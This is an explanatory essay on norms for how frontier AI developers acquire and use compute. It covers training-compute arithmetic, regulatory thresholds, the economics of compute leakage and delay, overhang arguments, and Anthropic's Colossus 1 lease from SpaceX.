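# Norms on how frontier AI developers acquire and use computing power

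## What compute is and what a norm about it can bind

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train, test and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the word also covers the chips that supply it. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and they buy or rent compute on a very large scale. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

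More compute generally yields more capable models, which may do more harm through misuse or accident. Some scholars and some developers therefore argue for norms on compute, meaning rules or shared expectations about how much of it a developer acquires and how the developer uses it.

### Chips, clusters and units

Training a large model takes specialised chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. A developer links thousands of them into a cluster to train one model. The unit of work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed.

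The size of a training run follows from four numbers:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is below 100 percent because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training.

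OpenAI's GPT-4 serves as an example. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). Nvidia's later H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and is about three times as good as the A100, which puts the A100 near 3.3 × 10^14. Ninety-five days are 8.2 million seconds. At 35 percent utilisation the run comes to

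25,000 × (3.3 × 10^14) × 0.35 × (8.2 × 10^6) ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

At 15 percent utilisation the estimate drops to about 10^25, so an outsider who knows the chips and the dates can still be wrong by a factor of two.

A GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour. The GPT-4 run used about 57 million A100-hours. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. Three A100s count as roughly one H100, so the run used about 19 million H100-hours.

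Analysts count whole fleets of chips in the same unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The median estimates for the others are 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These figures cover the computing power each developer uses, including what it rents. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies, so a norm that applied only to owned hardware would miss almost all the computing power they use.

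### What developers spend compute on

Training has two main phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a huge body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes well-graded behaviour more likely. Before either phase, developers run many experiments to find which methods work, and they use existing models to generate synthetic training data.

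Running a trained model is called inference. Much of it serves customers, and some happens inside the company, where staff and AI agents use the models to write code and do research. Safety research also needs compute to test models for dangerous abilities, study how they work and monitor what they do. These uses overlap. Training by reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, and an experiment on how a model reasons can help both safety and capabilities teams. "Capabilities compute" here means the compute used to make models more capable: training, experiments, data generation and the internal inference that supports them.

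The best recent evidence on how a developer divides its compute is the registration statement Anthropic filed in October 2026, before its planned stock market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* derives the following split from the filing.

| Anthropic's spending on compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All workloads | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
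| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Serving paying customers (at most) | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude (at most) | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |

The last three rows are the outlet's bounds and estimates, but the direction is clear enough. Revenue grew fourteenfold between the two periods, and the share of compute that went to customers fell. OpenAI's pattern differs somewhat, as Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference, after R&D had taken the larger part the year before.

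Only a small part of R&D compute spending goes into the training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu compared three companies' total R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of their final training runs. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of about $5 billion. At the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, whose stock market filings disclosed the totals, the figures were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The error bars are wide. Final runs would make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

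None of these breakdowns lists safety research separately. The closest figure is an OpenAI estimate from August 2026, reported by The Rundown AI, that monitoring its models for safety adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the monitored inference, though this varies widely between workloads. Because the estimate covers only monitored inference, it doesn't show what share of the total compute budget goes to safety.

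### How compute becomes capability

During training, the developer's software measures the error in the model's predictions, which researchers call the loss, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the error slightly smaller. With more compute a developer can train a larger model on more data, and the loss falls along a smooth curve. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. A common form is

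L = E + a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute in FLOP, E is the error that would remain however much compute one used, and a and b are constants fitted to experiments. Suppose, purely for illustration, that b is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of 11 percent. The next cut of 11 percent takes another factor of ten. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP costs an extra 9 × 10^24, and the following step, for the same proportional gain, costs 9 × 10^25. This is why frontier developers plan in multiples, and why each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before it.

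Loss is a technical measure, and its link to what a model can do in the world is less regular. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics argue that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a nearly correct answer as a failure. That may well be right, but the exact answer often matters, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives that as a reason to expect more apparent jumps. A developer can therefore forecast a planned model's loss fairly well, but its abilities rather less well.

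Compute is also only one of the inputs. The same article cites research which found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a fixed number of FLOP would achieve after three years what required sixteen times as many at the start.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and rising about 10,000-fold in total. Developers ran more chips in parallel, trained for longer and switched to better chips. Most of the growth came from higher spending. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys has risen by about 50% a year since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some twenty times the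 GPT-4 figure above. Newer runs may have used more, but developers seldom publish the number.

The trend has not been smooth. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer attributes this to a chip shortage and to the finding that extra reinforcement learning, which teaches models to reason at length, gave comparable gains with much less compute. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks it likely that GPT-5 took more compute in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The size of OpenAI's flagship training run would therefore have been a misleading measure of its restraint, since its overall compute use did not fall.

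### Three things a norm can bind

A norm can apply to the capacity a developer acquires, to the size of any one training run, or to the share of compute that goes to each use. The choice matters because a developer can comply with one kind of norm while doing what another kind would rule out.

Capacity is perhaps the easiest of these objects to see from outside, since it shows up as buildings, electricity and contracts. One can measure it in H100-equivalents, gigawatts or dollars. A norm on capacity has to take effect before a developer signs its contracts, because restraint after that means paying for idle machines or finding other work for them. Anthropic, for example, buys much of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and under its contracts with Google and Amazon it owes minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips, though it can leave its SpaceXAI contract on 90 days' notice after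 an initial period, according to Tom's Hardware. A cap on capacity is also the bluntest option, since it treats a chip that trains the next model the same as one that answers a customer's question or runs a safety test. And because compute is scarce, what one developer declines to buy may go to a competitor.

A training-run limit is a ceiling on the total FLOP of one run, or on the hardware a developer may use for it. It applies to the step that produces a new model, and leaves the developer free to own as many chips as it likes. Its weakness is that most R&D compute spending can fall outside the final training runs, as between 77 and 90 percent did in Denain and Wu's three cases. Such a limit also needs a definition of where a run begins and ends. Most estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU's AI Act also counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning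 (further training of an existing model), so the same model can have two quite different totals.

A capabilities-share limit caps capabilities compute as a fraction of a developer's total compute. This comes closest to what people worried about the speed of AI development care about, but it does not cap the absolute amount of capabilities compute. OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in 2025, so its capabilities compute would still have roughly doubled if it had halved its capabilities share over that year. The limit also depends on bookkeeping that outsiders cannot currently inspect. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split, which is why proposals for such limits usually come with proposals for audited accounts.

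### Norms, commitments, agreements and laws

A social norm is a shared expectation that people uphold through approval and disapproval. Nobody has to sign it, and a developer that ignores it loses reputation, staff or goodwill. A commitment is a rule that a company writes for itself, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for matching safeguards to its models' abilities. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned investors in the November filing that it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A commitment can have consequences, but the company interprets it and can change it.

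An agreement binds several developers or governments to one another, so that each restrains itself on the condition that the others do. This differs in practice from a commitment, which a developer can make alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets Anthropic's position as being that it will admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the company) on its own, but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. A law applies to everyone within its scope, whether or not they consent, and the state enforces it.

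AI laws in the EU and California set compute thresholds above which developers take on duties such as reporting to the authorities, assessing a model's risks and disclosing serious incidents. Developers may still train as many models above the thresholds as they wish. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 and California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 also set thresholds of 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order and the state's governor vetoed the bill.

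Lawmakers chose compute for this purpose because it is measurable, developers can estimate it before training starts, and large amounts are so expensive that the rules don't affect universities and small firms. But it is a rough proxy for danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and having a procedure for updating it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and want policymakers to be able to replace the metric itself if it stops working.

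The thresholds are also low relative to the computing capacity of the companies they cover. At 35 percent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million H100-hours, or about 33,000 H100s running for 100 days. That many chips is about 2 percent of the capacity that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of 2025.

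## What changes when one developer buys less compute or more

A competitor may buy the chips that a developer declines, so judging restraint requires estimating how much it reduces the world's total compute and how long it delays more capable models. Two short formulas give rough estimates, though their inputs are uncertain.

### How much of a cut other buyers take up

Suppose a developer cancels an order for 100,000 H100-equivalents. The drop in demand lowers the price, so other buyers take more than they otherwise would have and suppliers produce somewhat less. The global total falls only by the drop in production, and the part of the order that other buyers take up is called leakage.

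Two elasticities determine the split. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which suppliers change their output when the price changes by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand measures how far buyers change their purchases, which move the opposite way to the price, and e_d stands for its size without the minus sign. Let the cut be x percent of the market and the resulting fall in price p percent. Suppliers then produce e_s × p percent less, and other buyers take e_d × p percent more. The two changes must add up to the original cut:

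x = (e_s × p) + (e_d × p)

It follows that p = x / (e_s + e_d). The global reduction is e_s × p, and dividing it by x gives

share of the cut that is real = e_s / (e_s + e_d)

The remainder, e_d / (e_s + e_d), leaks.

As an illustration, suppose e_s is 0.1 and e_d is 1. A demand elasticity of 1 describes buyers with fixed budgets, who get about 1 percent more compute when the price drops by 1 percent. The real share is then 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent. When the 100,000 chips are cancelled, suppliers make about 9,000 fewer chips and other buyers take the remaining 91,000. If e_s is 0.5 instead, the real share is 0.5/1.5, or about 33 percent. If cheaper compute opened up so many new uses that e_d was 2, the real share at e_s = 0.1 would be below 5 percent.

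The same arithmetic applies to a developer that buys more. With the first pair of values, an extra order for 100,000 chips adds about 9,000 to world supply, and the developer gets the rest by outbidding other buyers.

The formula assumes that the developer is a small buyer. If the developer accounts for a fifth of the market, only the other four fifths can respond to the lower price, so e_d drops from 1 to 0.8 and the real share rises from 9 to 11 percent. A more serious limitation is that the formula covers only the number of chips, not how they are used. If the 91,000 chips go to companies that serve existing models to customers, frontier training shrinks by much more than 9 percent of the cut, but total risk could rise if the chips go to a less careful frontier developer.

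### Why supply is rigid now and looser over years

Supply responds least to price for chips already in a data centre. Their owner has paid for them and will rent them out at any price above the running cost, so e_s is close to zero and nearly all of a cut leaks to other buyers. The supply of new chips isn't much more responsive over a year or two, because suppliers have already sold most of what they can make. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*, the memory maker Micron has contracts for more than 75 percent of its deliveries for fiscal 2027, and Coherent, which makes optical components for data centres, has filled nearly all its capacity for that year.

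New chip factories take years to build, equip and qualify. TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox*, an opinion piece by a technology executive, cites a forecast that most near-term growth in memory supply will come from better processes in existing plants. It also cites a warning from the manufacturer SK Hynix that shortages of high-bandwidth memory, fast memory that AI chips need, may last until 2030. Electricity is another constraint. In Britain, applications for grid connections rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, largely because of data centres.

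Over a longer period, suppliers can respond. A company that approves a factory is betting that demand will hold up for several generations of chips, and a lasting fall in orders makes that bet less attractive. Memory makers cut production when prices collapsed in 2023, a year in which SK Hynix lost 7.73 trillion won, and TechRadar suggests that the experience still makes them cautious. A developer that lets a lease lapse next month mostly hands the machines to someone else, but one that credibly lowers its orders for 2030 may affect which factories get built. In that case, the share of the cut that reduces total computing power could plausibly be nearer to a third.

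### Prices and scarcity in 2026

For most of 2026, the market appeared to have rigid supply and fast-growing demand. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, but rents rose for the H100, which has been on sale since 2022. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report, cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 60 percent in a year. Silicon Data figures reported in iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) show H100 rents rising from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives a rise of 35 percent since January, and of 160 percent for the newer H200. The cloud company Nebius raised its list price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet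 Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

Sellers also rationed chips by means other than price. Hindustan Times reports that some cloud providers that used to rent clusters without a long commitment now require multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30 percent of the cost upfront. Some also ask start-ups for a guarantor. In Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026), investors and founders in India said that deliveries took three to four months even for companies with money to spend. Such queues make leakage worse than the formula suggests. If buyers are already waiting at the going price, the next in line takes whatever a developer gives up, even if the price does not fall.

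Planned capacity often failed to arrive. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told the Journal that companies had announced data centres and then cancelled them or built much smaller ones. The start-up Arcee lost a deal for capital and computing capacity because its partner's data centre ran late.

Scarcity also led competitors to rent from each other. According to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*, SpaceX's prospectus presents its lease to Anthropic as a way to earn money from unused compute. Google rents from SpaceX too. Compute that one frontier developer leaves idle can therefore end up with another, which is the kind of leakage that matters most for safety. Meta, however, debated whether to supply chips to Anthropic and decided against it for the time being, according to Hindustan Times.

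GPU rental prices fell in November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, relaying a report by The Information, says the on-demand price of Nvidia's B200 fell 8.8 percent between 8 and 24 November. One executive said that some multi-year rents had dropped by 30 to 40 percent. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59 percent of participants wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy. SpaceX cut its short-term price for small clusters of Nvidia's newest chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk, who runs the company, replied that rents were falling only for clusters below roughly 5,000 GPUs and were still rising for the large ones that suit training (reported in IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”*). He has an interest in saying so, but the distinction is sensible because a frontier developer can't replace one large connected cluster with scattered small ones. A single elasticity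 for "compute" is therefore a simplification.

Two events that autumn came close to testing leakage directly. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX, and that SpaceX was already offering them to others at about $5 an hour. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* notes that neither company has confirmed the non-renewal. The larger was a US rule, announced on 16 November, that restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. According to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, the hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, and Asian data centres offered their spare capacity to American buyers.

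The theory predicts this sequence, in which one group of buyers leaves, the price falls, and sellers look for replacements. But the episode isn't enough to estimate an elasticity, because nobody has published how much demand the rule removed, the price had already been falling during October, and Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* found no confirmed buyers for the surplus. Even after the price fell, a B300 cost far more than the $4.55 of a year earlier.

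### How long a cut delays a developer

While compute is growing, using less of it amounts to running behind schedule. Suppose a developer's compute would grow g-fold a year, from C today to C × g^t after t years, and the developer decides to use only a fraction s of it. It then has s × C × g^t. It reaches the level it would otherwise have had at time T when

s × g^t = g^T

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

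delay = t − T = ln(1/s) / ln(g) years

Frontier training compute has recently grown fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer that halves its compute is delayed by 0.693/1.609, or 0.43 years (about five months), which is the time compute takes to double. The next table gives the delay in months for other cuts and growth rates.

| Fraction of compute used | Twofold growth a year | Threefold growth | Fivefold growth |
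|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 39.9 | 25.2 | 17.2 |

If a developer's compute is growing fivefold a year, permanently halving it causes a single delay of five months. Slowing the growth rate causes a delay that gets longer over time. If growth drops to two-and-a-half-fold a year, the developer needs three and a half years to reach the level it would have reached in two. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) suggests that the most advanced developers might at some point agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models".

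The formula assumes that growth continues at a steady rate and that compute, rather than data or skilled staff, holds the developer back. It also assumes that the developer does not make up for the cut by moving chips from serving customers to training.

The most important assumption is that the cut leaves algorithmic progress unaffected. The formula gives the delay in reaching a certain amount of compute. Algorithms keep improving during that delay, so the developer can reach a given capability with less compute than before. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year, the denominator becomes ln(5) + ln(2.5), and the delay falls from five months to a little over three. But researchers need compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms. If algorithmic progress depended entirely on the developer's own compute, the cut would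 eventually slow that progress correspondingly, and the delay would return to five months.

By a crude calculation, the effect on the world's schedule is much smaller than the effect on one developer's. OpenAI had about 28 percent of the combined capacity that Epoch AI attributed to five leading developers at the end of 2025. If it had halved its use, the group's total would have dropped by 14 percent before leakage. Suppose that the pace of the frontier depends on this total and that all the leakage goes to the other four developers. If 9 percent of the cut is real, meaning that other buyers don't offset it, the total falls by 1.3 percent and the frontier is delayed by three days. If 33 percent is real, the delay is 11 days. If instead all the freed chips went to buyers outside the group, the delay would be about five weeks. The true figure depends on who takes up the chips and on how far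 ahead the developer is. When a leader has no close rival, almost all of its delay becomes a delay to the frontier.

### When rivals react

So far other buyers have responded only to the price. They may also respond to the purchase itself, because they fear falling behind or being unable to get chips later. Suppose that for every chip a developer buys, rivals raise their own planned purchases by r chips at an unchanged price. The effect on world supply is then

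(1 + r) × e_s / (e_s + e_d)

for each chip in the original order. With e_s = 0.1, e_d = 1 and r = 0.5, it rises from 9 to 14 percent. In the short run, then, an arms race in orders mostly drives up the price. It does more over the years in which suppliers can expand. With e_s = 0.5 and rivals who match every purchase, each chip ordered adds two thirds of a chip to world supply.

There is indirect evidence that buyers order more computing capacity than they need. Hindustan Times reports that some companies do this as a hedge. TechRadar explains that it is rational to apply early for power and land, and to ask for too much, when waiting may mean losing access. This can leave some buyers with unused capacity during a shortage. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) gives a second-hand account of brokers who say that developers have begun to resell rented compute they can't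 use. Fakti.bg reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same future orders.

None of this shows how rivals would react to a cut. They might order less too, which would make r positive and the cut more effective than the simple formula predicts. They might equally see a chance to overtake and order more, which would make r negative. With r = −0.5, the real share of a cut falls from 9 percent to less than 5. A developer is more likely to get the first reaction if it restrains itself publicly, on the condition that others do the same, than if it quietly stops ordering.

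### Compute overhang

Another objection is that restraint could succeed for a while and then make things worse by creating a compute overhang. This is a stock of unused chips that could allow a sudden jump in capabilities once the restraint ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates this with a hypothetical five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities. Hardware improves during the ban. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train with far more compute than ever before, and capabilities rise quickly towards the old trend. Safety researchers get little time with the intermediate models, and the public gets little time to adjust to them. Someone who thinks that most useful safety work requires access to advanced models could reasonably prefer steady progress to a pause followed by a sudden jump.

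OpenAI made this argument early, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Many at the company thought the safest combination was a short timeline to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a slow takeoff from the first AGI to more powerful successors, partly because an early start would leave "less of a compute overhang".

A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, supposes that during a three-year pause, compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow 64-fold while budgets for the largest runs double every year. The first run after the pause would then in effect be 64 × 64 × 8, or about 32,000, times as large as the last one before it. The two 64-fold figures look much too high. At recent rates, compute per dollar grows 3.4-fold in three years and algorithmic efficiency sixteenfold, which would make the jump about 430-fold. That is still very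 large, but uninterrupted growth at recent rates would have come to about 2,000-fold over the same three years.

The essay argues that even such a jump is unlikely. Chip production, research, infrastructure and recruitment all respond to demand from AI developers, so a pause would slow all of them, and developers would have to work through the bottlenecks one after another when it ended. An overhang does net harm only if developers use it up much faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. The essay also treats the overhang as a second-order effect and puts the burden of proof on those who claim it outweighs the time gained.

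Historical evidence gives the replies some support. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for an outside interruption followed by rapid catch-up, and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963, then rose very fast once drivers could get jet engines. Aircraft makers had kept developing those engines in the meantime, and record-breaking cars were a negligible part of their market. AI is a major part of the GPU market, so a pause would probably slow chip development as well. AI Impacts also notes that governments rarely lift bans completely. Scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and strict guidelines later replaced the suspension.

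These replies are strongest when the pause is a complete halt, which few people propose. Other commenters on the LessWrong essay object that a realistic pause would stop only the largest training runs, while companies kept buying chips to serve existing models and research on algorithms continued. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace, the asset manager Invesco similarly forecast that wider adoption would keep demand for compute growing even if frontier development slowed. If that is right, a limit on training runs alone could build up a considerable overhang, since developers could move chips from serving customers to training on the day the limit ended.

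The argument is also hard to reconcile with building more chips. In the discussion of *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, critics pointed out that if a chip shortage keeps takeoff slow, relieving the shortage makes takeoff faster. A defender replied that only idle chips are dangerous, and that chips put straight into use let developers find problems gradually. That distinction is fair, but it is a reason to use existing chips, not to produce more. The post's author later noted that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

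A delay may not outlast the restraint that caused it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models. In one, a developer that resumes catches up with the curve it would have followed anyway, so the five-month delay from halving its compute disappears. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate and the delay is permanent. The post places the truth somewhere in between.

How quickly a single developer can catch up after holding back depends largely on whether it bought chips. If it bought them and left them idle, it can catch up quickly. If it never bought them, it has to wait for new ones like any other buyer, and other buyers are already using most of the chips it passed up. Because of this leakage, unilateral restraint in buying removes little compute from the world and creates little overhang.

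## Whether a developer may buy capacity for frontier training or should cut its own use

If other buyers would take most of the compute a developer gives up, the developer can argue that it may as well buy it. Anthropic's lease of a data centre from SpaceX in May 2026 is a useful case for examining this argument because both companies have published the main terms and SpaceX trains frontier models of its own.

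### The Colossus 1 lease

Elon Musk's AI company used to train its Grok models at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use the whole site, which has over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and a capacity of more than 300 megawatts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That price also covers some capacity at the newer Colossus II, according to the SpaceX prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes.

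Anthropic gave customer demand as its reason, saying the capacity would go to Claude's subscribers. On the same day, it doubled how much most paying customers could use its coding tool, Claude Code, in any five-hour period. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, when the company had planned for tenfold. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* also describes the main use as inference for subscribers.

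SpaceX had unused computing capacity. An analyst told Axios that Colossus 1 had capacity "that Grok's user base never grew into", and Axios also cites a report that the company was using only 11 percent of its chips' potential. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites another report that mismatched chips and slow connections made it hard to link the site to SpaceX's other data centres. Musk's explanation, reported in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, was that training had already moved to Colossus II.

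The arrangement has since grown to a ceiling of $120.5 billion, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. It is one of several large contracts. The table below uses figures that Tom's Hardware took from Anthropic's October registration statement.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | Only on default |
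| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
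| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Only after a serious breach by AMD |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes its total from an amended filing of 10 November. That total is slightly above the $895.4 billion in Rijo's account. Colossus 1 is a small part of these commitments in terms of power, since its 300 megawatts equal about 3 percent of the roughly 10 gigawatts in the agreements with Amazon and with Google and Broadcom.

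### Capacity for customers and capacity for training

One unit of compute can largely replace another. A developer can therefore use every leased chip to serve customers and still train more than it otherwise would have, because the lease frees other chips for training. The lease's effect on training depends on what the developer would have done without it.

Suppose a developer has a million chips, with 650,000 used for research and training and 350,000 for serving customers. Customer demand then rises to 550,000 chips, so the developer leases 200,000 more and uses them all for customers. If it would otherwise have moved 200,000 chips out of research and training, the lease's only effect is to keep that work at 650,000 chips instead of 450,000. If it would otherwise have left the extra demand unmet, research and training would have kept 650,000 chips anyway, and the lease only increases capacity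 for customers.

Anthropic's behaviour before May fits the second case better. Morningstar reports that the company had been rationing access to Claude while most of its compute went to research, training and internal use. Customers were bearing the shortage, so the lease probably helped them first and had little immediate effect on training.

The distinction between buying capacity to serve customers and buying it for training matters less over time, because revenue from serving more customers pays for the next training run. Anthropic's spending on research and training has risen along with its sales.

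Readers can infer very little about how much a developer trains from its promise that a particular building will serve customers, because the hardware presents few obstacles to moving training between sites. Willison quotes Anthropic's presentation to investors, in which co-founder Tom Brown says that the company trains and serves Claude on all four major families of chips. It can therefore serve customers from Memphis and train on Google's or Amazon's chips. Colossus 1 is also large enough for frontier training. If each of its GPUs were only as fast as an H100, the site could perform about 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 35 percent utilisation, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. The mix of chip types might lower that figure considerably.

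### The case for buying

Anthropic accepts that it is developing a technology it considers dangerous. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how its models should behave, it calls this "a calculated bet". The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to others. Anthropic takes a similar position in its filing for investors, where it describes its "different approach from that of a typical company", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

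A developer at the frontier can study dangers that appear only in the strongest models. It can also try out a safety practice and show competitors that it is practical. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reports that Anthropic has given six employees of METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, access to its internal tools and systems. A small laboratory could give METR the same access, but METR would learn less about the most capable systems, and rivals would feel less pressure to follow.

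Lawmakers are also more likely to listen to a leading company. Anthropic has pitched a draft AI bill in Washington, but how it uses this influence is open to dispute. In 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark said New York's RAISE Act, a bill on safety plans and incident reports for frontier models, was too broad. The bill's author replied that some of Clark's criticism was misleading.

Staying at the frontier requires continual training. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer that stopped training would soon lose customers, and therefore much of its influence.

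This reasoning supports buying enough compute to remain among the leaders. It gives less support to purchases that widen a lead. Even for a developer that is behind, the gain depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Let q be the increase in the developer's chance of reaching some dangerous level of capability first. Let D be the difference in the risk of catastrophe between a rival getting there first and the careful developer doing so, and let a be the risk that the purchase adds by speeding everyone up. The purchase lowers total risk only if

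q × D > a

Suppose buying more capacity raises a careful developer's chance of being first by 5 percentage points, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if that developer wins but 20 percent if a rival does. The purchase then lowers the risk by 0.05 × 0.10, or half a percentage point. If the purchase also speeds up competition, and that adds more than half a percentage point of risk, it makes the world less safe.

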